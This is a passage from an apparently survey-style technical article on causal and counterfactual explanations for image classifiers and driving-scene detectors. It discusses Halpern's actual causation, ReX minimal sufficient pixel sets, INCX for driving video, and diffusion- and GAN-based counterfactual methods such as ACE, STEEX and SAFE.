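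If we add a bicycle, the score is 3, and masking either the person or the stripes removes the label. Each is now a cause in its own right, like the lightning and the match in a damper forest that needs both to catch fire. The definition separates two situations that an engineer would want to treat differently, because with the bicycle present, failing to detect the stripes would be enough to make the classifier miss the pedestrian.

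If we may add things to the image that scores 5, as well as hide patches, the absence of wheels becomes part of a cause. Masking the stripes and adding wheels lowers the score to 1 and removes the label, but neither change removes it alone. Halpern discusses a similar case, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. The antidote and the lack of poison together count as a cause of the drinker's survival. He finds this "not so unreasonable" but accepts that intuitions may differ, and he suggests excluding such causes by asking how normal the imagined alternative is. An engineer looking for things that could confuse the classifier may want to know about the missing wheels, but an accident investigator who counted absences as causes could list absent objects indefinitely.

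Freezing variables, which condition 2 allows, matters when a cause has a backup. Suppose a car's software consults the lidar only if the camera finds no pedestrian. The camera finds one, so the lidar check never runs, but it would have found the pedestrian too. The label would have been the same without the camera's detection. But if we freeze the lidar check at its actual result, no detection, and then remove the camera's detection, the label disappears, so the camera's detection is a cause. The lidar's ability to detect the pedestrian is not a cause, because the camera's detection would still produce the label without it, whatever we freeze.

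This works only if the model includes a variable for the result of the lidar check. Halpern shows that adding such variables can turn part of a cause into a cause. A network could give the same labels as before for images without wheels, but through three internal units. One is active for a person without stripes, one for stripes without a person, and one for both. The label is "pedestrian" if any of them is active. In the image with a score of 5, if we freeze the unit for stripes without a person at "inactive" and mask the person, no unit is active and the label is no longer "pedestrian", so the person alone is a cause.

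Halpern considers this a feature of the definition, because someone who includes the internal units presumably cares how the label came about. Two engineers with correct models of the same network can therefore disagree about whether the person caused the label, if only one model includes those units. Halpern also writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of actual cause is the "right" one, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

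Beckers instead defines an actual cause as part of a minimal sufficient explanation that would no longer be as good if that part took its alternative value. A visible person is enough for the label whether we show or mask the stripes, but a masked person is not. The person is therefore a cause, not just part of one, even in the model without internal units. In this example, Beckers and Halpern would agree on every score and label and differ only on what to call a cause.

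### Do pixels depend on one another?

If the inputs are causally independent, freezing some of them makes no difference, because they keep their actual values when we change the others. A cause is then a minimal set of inputs whose change alters the label. Researchers disagree about whether this applies to images.

Covering a cat's ear in an image doesn't change the pixels of its eye, even though an ear in one place usually means there is an eye nearby. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) concede that independence between pixels "might seem far-fetched" because of such correlations. In their 2026 paper on causal explanations, Chockler and colleagues add that a classifier works on data and not on what the data represent. Pixels are strongly correlated because the world that produced the image has causal structure, but masking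 some pixels disrupts those correlations without changing the other pixels. Methods that look for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for a label rely on this argument.

The objection is that the things in a scene depend on one another. A car's shadow, for example, would not be there without the car. Beckers writes that independence "rarely holds" among the features that people might act on. Chockler herself acknowledges a version of the problem in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024), which describes a pair of coupled pixels in which turning on the first turns off the second. The paper says that there may well be causal connections between pixels in an image, and that no current approach to explanation seems to deal with them.

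A hypothetical vehicle classifier illustrates where the two sides disagree. It adds 2 to its score if a car body is visible and 2 if a shadow is visible, and it outputs "vehicle" if the total is at least 2.

| Change | Body visible | Shadow visible | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes | 4 | vehicle |
| mask the body | no | yes | 2 | vehicle |
| mask the shadow | yes | no | 2 | vehicle |
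| take the car off the street | no | no | 0 | not vehicle |

Masking the pixels of the car's body leaves the shadow's pixels unchanged, so the two groups of pixels are independent, as Chockler and her co-authors maintain. Neither group is a cause of the label by itself, because the other would have been enough to produce it. The physical car is a cause by the simplest test, since the label disappears without it, and its shadow depends on it, as the critics maintain. Both sides are right about their own variables, and the error is to apply a conclusion about pixels to objects on the street, or the reverse. For example, an engineer who blacks out the body in the image and still gets the label "vehicle" might wrongly conclude that the classifier would have reported a vehicle on an empty road, where there would be no shadow either.

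The limits Chockler and colleagues place on their claim fit this diagnosis. In 2023, they excluded tabular data, where a column might hold a person's income. In 2026, they added that independence may fail for concept bottleneck models, which first score concepts that a person can name and then compute the label from those scores.

Beckers shows how much we lose by assuming independence where it fails. In his example, adapted from earlier work by Karimi and colleagues, a bank grants a loan if

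income + 5 × savings > 225,000

and savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and a deposit of 2,500 has savings of 25,000. The formula gives 200,000, so the bank refuses the loan. If we hold savings fixed, the applicant needs an income of more than 100,000. If savings rise with income, anything over 85,000 is enough. Both answers are correct counterfactuals about the same refusal.

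Beckers proves that this difference disappears if no input influences another, as do several distinctions between kinds of sufficiency and kinds of cause. He argues that an explanation should state which variables must stay at their actual values and which ones nobody may interfere with, but he doesn't say that either answer is the right one. For example, an applicant who is told that 85,000 is enough also needs to know that spending the savings will lead to another refusal.

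### Karimi's theorems

Karimi argues that explanation methods keep disagreeing because their makers have not aimed at the true causal model, which he regards as the ground truth. He reduces explanation to six questions. Two are about what explains the data's distribution and which underlying factors generate the data. Two are about how the AI model turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. The last two are about why the model made a particular decision and why that decision would have differed for another input. He defines an answer as complete if it matches the true causal model's answer.

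His first theorem is that the true model is sufficient to answer all six questions accurately and completely, provided it has no causal loops or unmeasured common causes and its background conditions are well defined. This follows almost immediately, because a full structural causal model determines the result of every observation, intervention and counterfactual, and those results are by definition the correct answers.

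According to the second theorem, any model that differs from the true one in even one equation, or in the distribution of the background conditions, gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. This follows because Karimi assumes that any two different models give different answers to at least one of the questions, and the true model's answers are correct by definition.

Nothing in these steps is specific to causation. Suppose we define a correct answer about a city as whatever the true street map shows, and choose questions so that any two maps differ on at least one answer. We can then prove in the same way that only the true map gives the correct answer to every question. The true model can still serve as an ideal, but defining it as one can't show that people who explain classifiers without a causal model are making a mistake.

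The assumption is also stronger than it looks. Suppose U is a fair coin toss, recorded as 0 or 1. A model in which X = U and one in which X = 1 − U have different equations, but they agree on every observation of X, on the effects of setting it, and on every counterfactual about it. They differ only on how U is recorded, which no engineer or court needs to know. The theorem therefore doesn't show that anyone needs the whole true model to answer a particular question about a particular label.

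Karimi's argument about how a model processes its inputs is even weaker when applied to a classifier. He writes that without causal information, we can estimate only how outputs vary with inputs in the data. This is true for someone who has only a log of images and labels, but not for an engineer who can run the network.

By Karimi's definition, the network's engineers can already give complete answers about how it computes its output. They still want an explanation, because nobody can follow billions of operations. Karimi recognises this and calls for methods that group the operations into concepts people can understand. He also writes that no single choice of variables is "correct" for everyone. This makes it harder to speak of a single ground truth, because in Halpern's examples two correct models with different variables give different actual causes.

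Karimi's case is much stronger for questions about the street, which we can't answer by running the network. Since a full causal model of a street scene is usually out of reach, he recommends partial models based on known relationships. Even a very small one can help, since an engineer who knows only that cars cast shadows has reason to mask the shadow along with the car.

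## Finding the pixels that are enough for a classification

Engineers can't write down a full causal model of a street, but they can write one of how masking parts of an image affects its label. Hana Chockler, Joseph Halpern, David Kelly and their colleagues model a classifier this way. Each pixel has a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked. A single output variable is 1 if the network gives the masked image the same label as the original and 0 otherwise.

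The network itself is the equation for the output in the causal model, so finding the result of any one intervention takes one run. The causal model assumes that pixels don't affect one another, which is true of the pixels but not of the objects they show.

Chockler and colleagues define an explanation as a *minimal sufficient pixel set*. If we mask all pixels outside this set, the classifier still gives the original label, and no smaller set inside it has this property. A pixel's *degree of responsibility* is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation contains it.

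With all its patches visible, the three-patch example scores 3 and is labeled "pedestrian". The person alone scores 3 and the stripes alone score 2, so each is enough for that label. The wheels alone score −2. The person and the stripes are therefore the two minimal sufficient sets. Each of these patches has a responsibility of 1, and the wheels have a responsibility of 0.

A ranking of the patches doesn't show which sets of patches are sufficient for the label. Suppose two simpler classifiers look only at the person and the stripes, and both are visible. One outputs "pedestrian" if it finds either of them, and the other only if it finds both. The Shapley values for the label are 1/2 and 1/2 in both cases, so the attribution maps are identical. But the first classifier has two sufficient sets of one patch each, while the second has one set of both patches. An engineer would want to know which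 classifier is in the car, because only the first labels an empty crossing "pedestrian".

Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, an election with three voters in which one vote is enough to win. Under their definition, each vote for the candidate explains the victory by itself. Under a definition by Mothilal and colleagues, only all three votes together count as an explanation, which Chockler and Halpern find unintuitive. Applied to a street scene, that second definition would also hide that stripes alone can produce the label.

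Finding a minimal sufficient set exactly is impractical for a real image. One run of the network confirms that a set is sufficient, but confirming that it is minimal requires ruling out every smaller set inside it. A set of 2,000 pixels contains more than 10⁶⁰⁰ smaller sets. Removing pixels one at a time is unreliable, because the label may disappear when one pixel is removed and return when a few more are. Chockler and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They also prove that computing exact responsibility is intractable, so practical tools approximate both the minimal set and the responsibility values.

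### How ReX searches an image

The group's tool is ReX, which grew out of *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021). The June 2026 journal paper demonstrates it on a photograph of a bus with a person blocking its middle. The network ResNet50 still labels the photograph "bus".

ReX first cuts the image into four rectangles at random. There are 15 ways to leave at least one of them visible, and ReX runs the network on 14, since it already has the label of the whole image. Suppose the two left-hand rectangles keep the label "bus" together but not separately. Each then has a responsibility of 1/2. ReX cuts one of them into four smaller rectangles and repeats the procedure with the other visible, then swaps their roles. It stops when a rectangle has fewer than ten pixels or when all four have the same responsibility. By default, it saves time by exploring only the smallest combination that keeps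 the label.

The first cut can affect the result. If the decisive part is exactly in the centre, for example, each quarter contains a piece of it and all four look equally important. ReX therefore starts again from different random cuts, 20 by default, and averages the results into a map of responsibility. For the bus, the map from one start is crude, but with more starts it develops a peak on either side of the person. After 100 starts, the peak around the rear tyre dominates.

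In the last step, ReX masks the whole image and uncovers pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier gives the original label again. Chockler and colleagues extracted two different sets of pixels for the bus from a map averaged over 30 starts. One was the rear tyre alone. The other was mostly the front tyre, with a small piece of the rear one, which suggests that the front tyre isn't quite enough by itself.

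ReX tests each set on the network, so the set is sufficient. It may not be minimal, because ReX never checks whether pixels it uncovered early have become unnecessary. The search also assumes that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible rectangles. The researchers accept that this assumption can fail, especially in images designed to fool a network, but say they have not seen it fail in practice. With these shortcuts, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels rather than exponentially.

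### A tyre on a black background

ReX shows that the rear tyre is enough for "bus" by giving the network an image of a tyre surrounded by the masking value. This image is off-distribution, since the training photographs don't include tyres on a blank background. Chockler and colleagues argue that a partly covered image is valid because one real object can stand in front of another. Even so, the network may not use the same evidence in an intact street scene as in an image that is 96% blank.

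The masking value also affects which pixels a minimal set can contain. If the value is black, masking a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so no minimal set contains that pixel. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same limitation.

To test a detector on photographs of seals, *On Thin Ice* (2025) replaced important regions with different fillings and counted how often the detection disappeared. The average background colour removed it in 97% of cases, random noise in 80% and blur in only 21%. Black removed it in 100%, although that figure seems to cover only the 44 of 76 images for which the search succeeded. Whether a region looks necessary to this detector therefore depends heavily on whether one hides or blurs it.

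Painting in realistic background makes the images more natural, but the result can still depend on which replacement is used. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), two replacements for the same seal looked alike, but one produced no detection and the other produced a detection with a confidence of 0.45.

One remedy is to require that a set of pixels keep its label under several masking functions, as Kelly and Chockler's stricter definition does, although their experiments use only a constant value of 0. A stronger requirement is that the set keep its label whatever the other pixels are. Chockler and colleagues reject this for images because they find the explanations much less intuitive, but it is closer to what people usually mean by "enough". A ReX result should be read as "enough for the label 'bus' against this background",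 and the report should state the background.

### Comparing the sizes of explanations

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other methods on several photograph collections, none of them made for driving. The table shows the average share of the image that the extracted set covers in VOC, a standard collection of everyday photographs.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
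| ReX | 4.3% | 3.6% | 22.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 8.3% | 5.6% | 71.5% |
| LIME | 11.2% | 6.9% | 27.7% |
| RISE | 12.7% | 7.6% | 40.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 49.0% | 41.5% | 56.5% |
| Kernel SHAP | 77.4% | 57.4% | 66.9% |

The other methods don't look for sufficient sets, so the researchers ranked the pixels by each method's map and applied ReX's extraction step to each ranking to get set sizes. The table therefore measures how well each ranking works for finding sufficient sets, which only ReX was built to do. Kernel SHAP estimates average contributions, and its 77.4% doesn't show that these estimates are wrong.

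A smaller set isn't necessarily a better explanation. If a network combines evidence from a fifth of the image, an accurate explanation should cover that fifth. The vision transformer may be such a network, and the researchers suggest that large sets are a feature of this model. The table does show that ReX finds compact sufficient sets more reliably than the alternatives, and in a reasonable time. It took about six seconds per image, while RISE took about ten just to compute its map.

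Two other common measures, introduced with RISE, are insertion and deletion. For the *insertion score*, one starts with a fully masked image, uncovers pixels from the most to the least important according to the map, and takes the area under the curve of the network's confidence in the original label. A good ranking should make confidence rise quickly, so higher is better. For the *deletion score*, one starts with the full image and masks pixels in the same order. Confidence should fall quickly, so lower is supposed to be better. Chockler and colleagues divide both scores by the confidence for the full image, so a score can exceed 1 if some pixels had been lowering confidence.

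On VOC with ResNet50, ReX has an insertion score of 1.22, compared with 1.05 for Grad-CAM and 0.96 for LIME. But with the vision transformer, LIME does slightly better than ReX on all four collections. Insertion also repeats what ReX does when it extracts a set of pixels, so it is not an independent test of the approach.

ReX does less well on deletion, scoring 0.21 on VOC with ResNet50, compared with 0.12 for integrated gradients. The researchers argue that deletion is a poor measure because an image can contain several sufficient sets. A photograph of a starfish has a deletion score of 0.32, which looks bad, but its responsibility map has four peaks, each of which is enough for the label, so confidence stays high until all four are gone. The three-patch classifier behaves the same way for a person on a striped crossing without a bicycle, since masking the most important patch leaves the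 label unchanged.

This is a convincing reason not to compare deletion scores between images, but it doesn't by itself explain why integrated gradients does better than ReX on the *same* images. The researchers suggest that methods with low scores remove pixels almost at random after the first sufficient set, which breaks up the remaining patterns. That is plausible, and comparing these methods with entirely random deletion would help to test it.

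The researchers also measure how much of each set lies inside a human-drawn outline of the object. For ResNet50 on VOC, the share is 64% for ReX and 32% for Grad-CAM, but on another collection, ECSSD, it is 62% for ReX and 67% for Grad-CAM. The measure assumes that the network should have used the object itself. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers agree that a good explanation should reveal the information a model uses, even if it isn't intuitive to people. By that standard, a set outside the outline may be correct.

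### Pixels the label can't do without

If a car's camera fails to capture a sufficient set, the label may or may not change. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a *necessary* set as a minimal set of pixels that changes the label when only those pixels are masked. A *complete* set is both sufficient and necessary, and no smaller set inside it is both. The table applies these definitions to two images from the three-patch example.

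| Visible patches | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal necessary sets | Complete sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| person, stripes and wheels (score 3) | person; stripes | person; stripes | person; stripes |
| person and stripes (score 5) | person; stripes | person and stripes together | person and stripes together |

The sufficient sets are the same for both images, so only the necessary sets reveal that the bicycle makes the label fragile.

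The necessary sets are also the actual causes of the label in these images under Halpern's definition. Sufficient sets are less directly related to that definition. Chockler and colleagues prove that if a *fully masked* image has a different label from the original, masking a minimal sufficient set is an actual cause of the original label's absence from the masked image. An accident investigator would usually want the causes of the label in the photograph instead.

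A sufficient set can produce the same label as the whole image with much lower confidence. In one photograph, ResNet50 identified a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient set gave the same label a confidence of only 0.04, which was still higher than for any of the other 999 classes. A car's detector would normally discard a detection that weak. The complete set raised the confidence to about 0.76, and masking that set changed the label to "toilet seat". Kelly and Chockler had to uncover 82% of the image to return to exactly 0.6. The additional pixels lowered confidence in "washbasin", although the network labelled them "washbasin" when given them alone.

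Across three networks and three image collections, the sufficient sets of pixels from ReX covered about 4% of the image on average, compared with about 14% for LIME. Complete sets that also matched the original confidence covered about 53% with ReX's ranking and 54% with LIME's. ReX's size advantage almost disappears when an explanation has to match the confidence as well as the label.

The label a network gives after a complete set is masked can be informative. When the researchers masked the muzzle of a colobus monkey, the network labelled it a guenon, another kind of monkey, so it evidently used the muzzle to choose between species. Another network wrongly labelled a photograph "ox" with a confidence of 0.29, and the label changed to "moped" when the complete set was masked. An investigator who found such a result in a street scene would know which pixels had made the difference, but not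 whether other pixels could have done the same.

### More than one sufficient set

Most explanation tools return a single explanation, which can be falsely reassuring. In their 2023 work on multiple explanations, Chockler and colleagues examined a photograph that ResNet50 labelled "tennis racket". They found two sufficient sets of pixels that included parts of the racket, and a third that was just part of the player's shorts. The shorts alone gave the label a confidence of 0.25, compared with 0.23 for each of the other two sets. An engineer who saw only one of the sets with the racket would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

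The tool MULTEX starts from ReX's responsibility map. It uncovers a small circle at a random position and enlarges it until the classifier gives the original label. If the label doesn't appear, MULTEX moves the circle towards an area of higher responsibility and tries again. It then removes unnecessary pixels and keeps sets that overlap no more than the user allows. This takes about 15 seconds per image.

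MULTEX searched 3,923 ImageNet photographs, classified by ResNet50, for sufficient sets of pixels that did not overlap. It found only one such set in about 8% of the photographs and at least two in the rest. When each set had to reach 90% of the original confidence, the share of photographs with only one rose to 52%. Many images therefore contain several separate regions that can each produce the label, but often with lower confidence.

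Some classifiers have too many minimal sufficient sets to list. Suppose a network labels an image "green" if at least half its pixels are green. In an entirely green image, any half of the pixels is then a minimal sufficient set. An image with 10 pixels has 252 such sets, and one with 20 has 184,756. Chockler and colleagues prove that no image with the same number of pixels can have more. If a search finds three sets and none contains the crossing stripes, the stripes might also have been enough.

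### When the network finds nothing

After a crash, investigators may need to explain why a detector did not report a pedestrian. Minimal sufficient sets can't explain this if the network also outputs "not pedestrian" for a fully masked image, because no pixels are then needed for that label and the only minimal sufficient set is empty. In the three-patch example, the explanation is then the same for an empty street as for a person pushing a bicycle across an unmarked road.

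One can instead look for pixels that would have been enough for the missing label. The person pushing the bicycle scores 3 alone, which is enough for "pedestrian", but the visible wheels lower the score to 1 and prevent that label. Like an attribution map, this search can't show that adding stripes would have helped.

A network can also respond to an absence directly. *What is Missing?* (2026) built a small network with an output that detects movement from left to right only if nothing moves from right to left. Attribution maps highlighted the movement to the right but did not show that the absence of movement to the left also mattered. The paper finds that such dependencies on missing concepts are common.

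Chockler and Halpern consider a scan that a medical classifier labels "no tumor". They would explain the label with a set of pixels whose values make it highly probable. Changing those pixels, perhaps along with others, must also be able to change the label to "tumor". Because tumours are rare, almost any scan gets the label "no tumor", so a single uninformative pixel might qualify as an explanation. They propose calculating the probability only over patients whose doctors already suspect a tumour, and requiring it to be very close to 1. The explanation then has to cover all the likely tumour sites.

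Ranking the pixels doesn't help to find a set that is enough for "no tumour", since a tumour could be anywhere in the brain and no pixel stands out. If the minimum size of a tumour is known, Chockler and Halpern suggest a "net" of pixels that can't belong to a tumour, with gaps too small to contain one. The same idea could explain "no pedestrian" on a stretch of road, with a finer net further away, where pedestrians look smaller. It would explain why the network found no pedestrian only if the network itself uses the pixels in the net as evidence against one.

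*Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis* (Kelly and colleagues, 2025) turns the approach into a tool called nito. It calculates a template in advance from the model and its dataset, then projects the template onto each new scan. The paper discusses extending nito to general image classifiers. Street scenes would be harder, because the likely positions of pedestrians change with every frame.

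When an object detector misses an object, the cause may be a step in the detector rather than the pixels. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) divides a typical detector into four successive steps and points out that a failure at any of them can make it miss an object. In an example from *DExT* (2022), a detector classified a motorcycle correctly but did not report it, because its confidence was 0.13 and the threshold for reporting was 0.5. With a threshold of 0.1, it would have reported the motorcycle, probably along with many false alarms. An investigator should therefore check the discarded detections before masking any pixels.

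### Sufficient sets in driving video

*Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) applies sufficient sets to video from four driving datasets. The study covers detected objects, not planned movement. Its tool, INCX, is designed to need less computation than D-RISE, which in these experiments ran the detector on 1,000 masked copies of every frame.

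INCX uses D-RISE only for the first frame. A tracker then matches each object to its box in the next frame, and INCX moves and rescales the attribution map in the same way as the box. If a car's box shifts 40 pixels to the left and grows by 10%, so does the map. To extract a sufficient set of pixels, INCX masks all pixels below an importance threshold and checks whether the detector still finds the object. It finds a suitable threshold by binary search, starting near the previous frame's result.

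With the detector Faster R-CNN on the dataset BDD100K, INCX reduced the reported time from 170.55 seconds to 1.06, a factor of about 161. This is the only one of the twelve combinations of detector and dataset that exceeds a factor of 100, although Calderón-Peña and colleagues describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude in most cases. The median factor is about 14 and the lowest is about 6. If the times are per frame, as the number of D-RISE runs suggests, even the fastest combination is too slow to keep up with video at ten frames per second. INCX would still make it much faster to examine a recording after an accident.

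INCX assumes that objects are rigid and don't rotate. This is reasonable for a car ahead on a straight road, but a car turning at a junction rotates, and a pedestrian's arms and legs move. INCX's maps were nonetheless similar to those that D-RISE computed separately for each frame, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. The sufficient sets agreed less well. For Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, the correlation between the maps was 0.94, but only a third of the pixels in either method's set were in both. Both sets may still be correct, because a detection can have several sufficient sets.

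INCX moves the whole map with the object, which is a more serious problem for anyone looking for spurious correlations. If a detector relies on crossing stripes beside a pedestrian, the highlighted area moves with the pedestrian while the stripes stay in place. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) found that sufficient sets in object detection often include pixels outside the bounding box. INCX tests each extracted set on the detector, so the set is still sufficient, but it may include many unnecessary pixels because the map is misplaced.

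Binary search also assumes that sufficiency is monotonic, meaning that once the visible pixels are enough for a detection, uncovering more never removes it. Kelly and Chockler, who both worked on INCX, later showed that this isn't true of image classifiers. The three-patch classifier is also a counterexample. Suppose a map ranks the person first, the wheels second and the stripes third. The person alone scores 3, the person and wheels score 1, and all three score 3. A binary search that first tests the top two patches would get "not pedestrian" and return all three, even though the person alone was enough.

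## Counterfactual images: the smallest change that alters the decision

A counterfactual image is an edited version of the input, changed as little as possible, that the network classifies differently. Unlike a mask, the edit can add things to the picture, such as crossing stripes on an unmarked road.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the usual formulation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted people to be able to understand and contest automated decisions without companies having to reveal how their systems work. In their example, a loan applicant learns that the bank refused her because her income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £45,000. A counterfactual explanation changes some variables, holds the others constant, and states the output that would have resulted. Ideally, the changes are as small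 as possible.

Finding such an explanation is a minimisation problem. In a common version, one picks the desired output t and looks for the input x′ that minimises

(f(x′) − t)² + λ × d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the target, and d(x, x′) is the distance from the original input x. The number λ sets how much the distance counts. If λ is too large, the best solution is to change nothing. If λ is small enough, the solution is the smallest change that reaches the target.

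Wachter and colleagues point out that making a counterfactual statement about a system doesn't require knowing the causal structure of the world, because the statement describes only how the system responds to its inputs.

### Why the smallest change is usually invisible

The three-patch classifier gives a person pushing a bicycle across an unmarked road a score of 1, one point short of "pedestrian". If its inputs could take any value, not just 0 and 1, the nearest input by straight-line distance that scores 2 would have a person 18% more visible, wheels 12% fainter, and stripes 12% visible. Nothing has clearly appeared or disappeared, and no camera could record a person who is more than fully visible.

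This problem is worse in real images because they have so many inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Suppose moving any one of them from black to full brightness would change the score by 0.01. If we move every number by one of the 255 steps of brightness, each in the direction that pushes the score towards a different label, the score changes by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. A change too small to see would therefore be enough to flip any label in the three-patch example.

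An image altered in this way is an *adversarial example*. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, since both are small changes that alter the output. In their view, the two differ in what the change means to a person, so researchers need ways to interpret what a network's hidden layers represent.

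An engineer can learn from an adversarial example that the network is fragile, but not whether it relied on the wheels or the stripes. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) write in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that users can't notice adversarial changes and so get no real feedback from them. The methods that followed Wachter's proposal therefore restrict the search to changes that people can see.

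### Restricting the search to visible changes

One option is to take the change from another photograph. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start with an image I of one class and an image I′ that the network assigns to the target class. The network turns each image into a grid of cells, each with its own list of features. The method copies cells from the second grid to the first until the output changes, using as few copies as possible:

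f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here f(I) is the grid for image I, P rearranges the cells of the second grid, and a is 1 for each cell to replace and 0 for each cell to keep. There are too many combinations to test all of them, so the method tries copying each cell of the second grid into each position in the first, one at a time, keeps the copy that most increases the probability of the target class, and repeats. On a 7 × 7 grid, the first step takes 49 × 49 = 2,401 trials.

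Goyal and colleagues mention a self-driving car mistaking a fire hydrant for a stop sign as an example of an error that needs explaining, but their main experiments used birds. To explain why a network labelled a bird "crested auklet" rather than "red-faced cormorant", their method highlighted the beaks in both photographs. People learning to tell bird species apart did better when they saw these highlights as well as example images.

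The copying takes place inside the network, so there is generally no edited picture to look at. *SCOUT* (2020) criticises the method for sometimes highlighting irrelevant regions such as the background, though the network may have used the background to make its decision. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, 2022) looks for semantically consistent swaps, such as a beak for a beak.

A generative model can produce an actual picture. It turns a short list of numbers, the code z, into a realistic image G(z). The method Revise, which Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, describe and test, changes the code instead of the pixels. It minimises

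loss(f(G(z′)), t) + λ × ‖G(z′) − x‖₁

starting from the code of the original image. The model has learned to produce images like those in its training data, so the search is much less likely to end in invisible noise. But a small step in the code can alter many parts of the picture at once, and the search can fail altogether. In an earlier test on handwritten digits, it failed for 22% of the images.

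Jeanneret and colleagues instead turn adversarial changes into visible ones. Their method, ACE, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. Before the classifier receives the edited image, ACE adds a little noise to it and lets the diffusion model clean it up. This cleaning, written F, also removes the fine patterns that adversarial attacks depend on. ACE then runs an ordinary attack through both stages, minimising

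loss(f(F(x′)), t) + λ × d(x′, x)

An attack can now succeed only with changes that the cleaning doesn't remove, and these tend to be large enough to see. The classifier stays the same. In a second step, ACE marks the areas that changed most, restores the original image everywhere else, and blends the two parts.

The researchers also tested two of ACE's explanations on real people. Several edited portraits suggested that a frown could change a classifier's label from "young" to "old". They photographed one person before and after frowning, in the same surroundings, and the label changed as predicted. Other edits suggested that the same classifier associated high cheekbones and red cheeks with smiling. It labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones "smiling", and red make-up raised its confidence. These are single cases, but they show how to check an explanation outside the image. For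 a street classifier, one could lay temporary stripes on a test track and see whether the decision changes.

### Changing driving scenes

STEEX, OCTET and SAFE are counterfactual methods built for driving scenes, and all three explain a driving decision rather than an object label. Their scenes come from BDD100k, a collection of 100,000 driving images. The decision models for STEEX and SAFE were networks trained on BDD-OIA, which contains about 20,000 of those scenes labeled with the appropriate actions.

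*STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) uses one network to divide the scene into labelled regions such as road, car and traffic light. An encoder then computes a style code for each kind of region, and a generator rebuilds the scene from the regions and their codes. STEEX changes the codes until the decision changes but keeps the layout, so it can turn a traffic light green but can't remove the car in front. The user can also restrict the changes to certain kinds of region. The decision model was a DenseNet121, a convolutional network that chose between "forward" and "slow down" from images of 512 × 256 pixels.

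OCTET, published by an overlapping team in 2023, can change each object's position as well as its appearance, so it doesn't depend on a fixed layout (Atakishiyev and colleagues). In an example from Zablocki's *Explaining vision-based driving models* (2025), a decision model rules out moving to the left lane but would allow the move in the edited scene. The user can limit the changes to the road or to one yellow car.

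Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, object that when users choose which features may change, a smaller change elsewhere may go unnoticed. Their method computes a Grad-CAM map of the decision and passes it, with the image and the target decision, to a generator. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell edited images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic edits. A further term penalises changes outside the highlighted area:

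‖(x − x′) ∘ (1 − s)‖₁

where s is the map, with values near 1 in the highlighted area. The decision model was a ResNet50 that chose between moving forward and stopping or slowing down, and the images measured 128 × 256 pixels.

In one scene, SAFE changed the decision from "stop" to "go" by fading out the vehicle ahead. SAFE changed the decision in 94% of scenes, compared with about 55% to 56% for two similar generators without the map, so the map or the new penalty evidently helped.

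The table shows how often each method produced the target decision and how realistic its images were. FID measures realism by comparing statistics of the features a network computes from edited and real images, and lower values are better. DiME is an earlier diffusion method by Jeanneret's group.

| Method | Figures given by | Decision changed | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEEX | Jeanneret and colleagues | 99.5% | 58.8 |
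| DiME | Jeanneret and colleagues | 90.5% | 7.9 |
| ACE | Jeanneret and colleagues | 99.9% | 1.0 |
| STEEX | Samadi and colleagues | 97.3% | 61.4 |
| OCTET | Samadi and colleagues | 96.1% | 55.0 |
| SAFE | Samadi and colleagues | 93.8% | 28.5 |

The two papers report different figures for STEEX, although both attribute them to earlier publications. The results for SAFE and ACE aren't directly comparable either, because the image sizes and decision models differ.

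ACE's FID also overstates how realistic its images are. An edited image shares most of its pixels with the original, so comparing a set of edited images with their own originals mainly measures how much was copied. When Jeanneret and colleagues compared the edited images with other real images, ACE's FID rose from 1.0 to 6.3 and DiME's from 7.9 to 11.4. ACE's images still scored as more realistic than DiME's, but by a much smaller factor.

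None of these figures measures how well the methods explain object labels. The closest evidence is a small test of whether ACE could edit ImageNet photographs so that a ResNet50 classified one animal as another. With the distance measure used in the table, ACE succeeded for 77% of images for cheetahs and cougars but only 47% for zebras and sorrel horses. A different distance measure raised these rates to 95% and 81%. Jeanneret and colleagues suggest that an arbitrary target class may not suit the scene, because the network also uses the animal's surroundings.

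### Whether the images help people find a flaw

Zablocki, who worked on STEEX and OCTET, reports a user study with OCTET on a classifier that decided whether the car could turn right. The participants didn't know that obstacles on both sides of the road influenced the decision, though only those on the right should have. Twenty people saw counterfactual explanations and another 20 did not.

| Group | Predicted the classifier's decisions on new scenes | Found the flaw |
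|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 52% | 0% |
| Counterfactual images | 70% | 65% |

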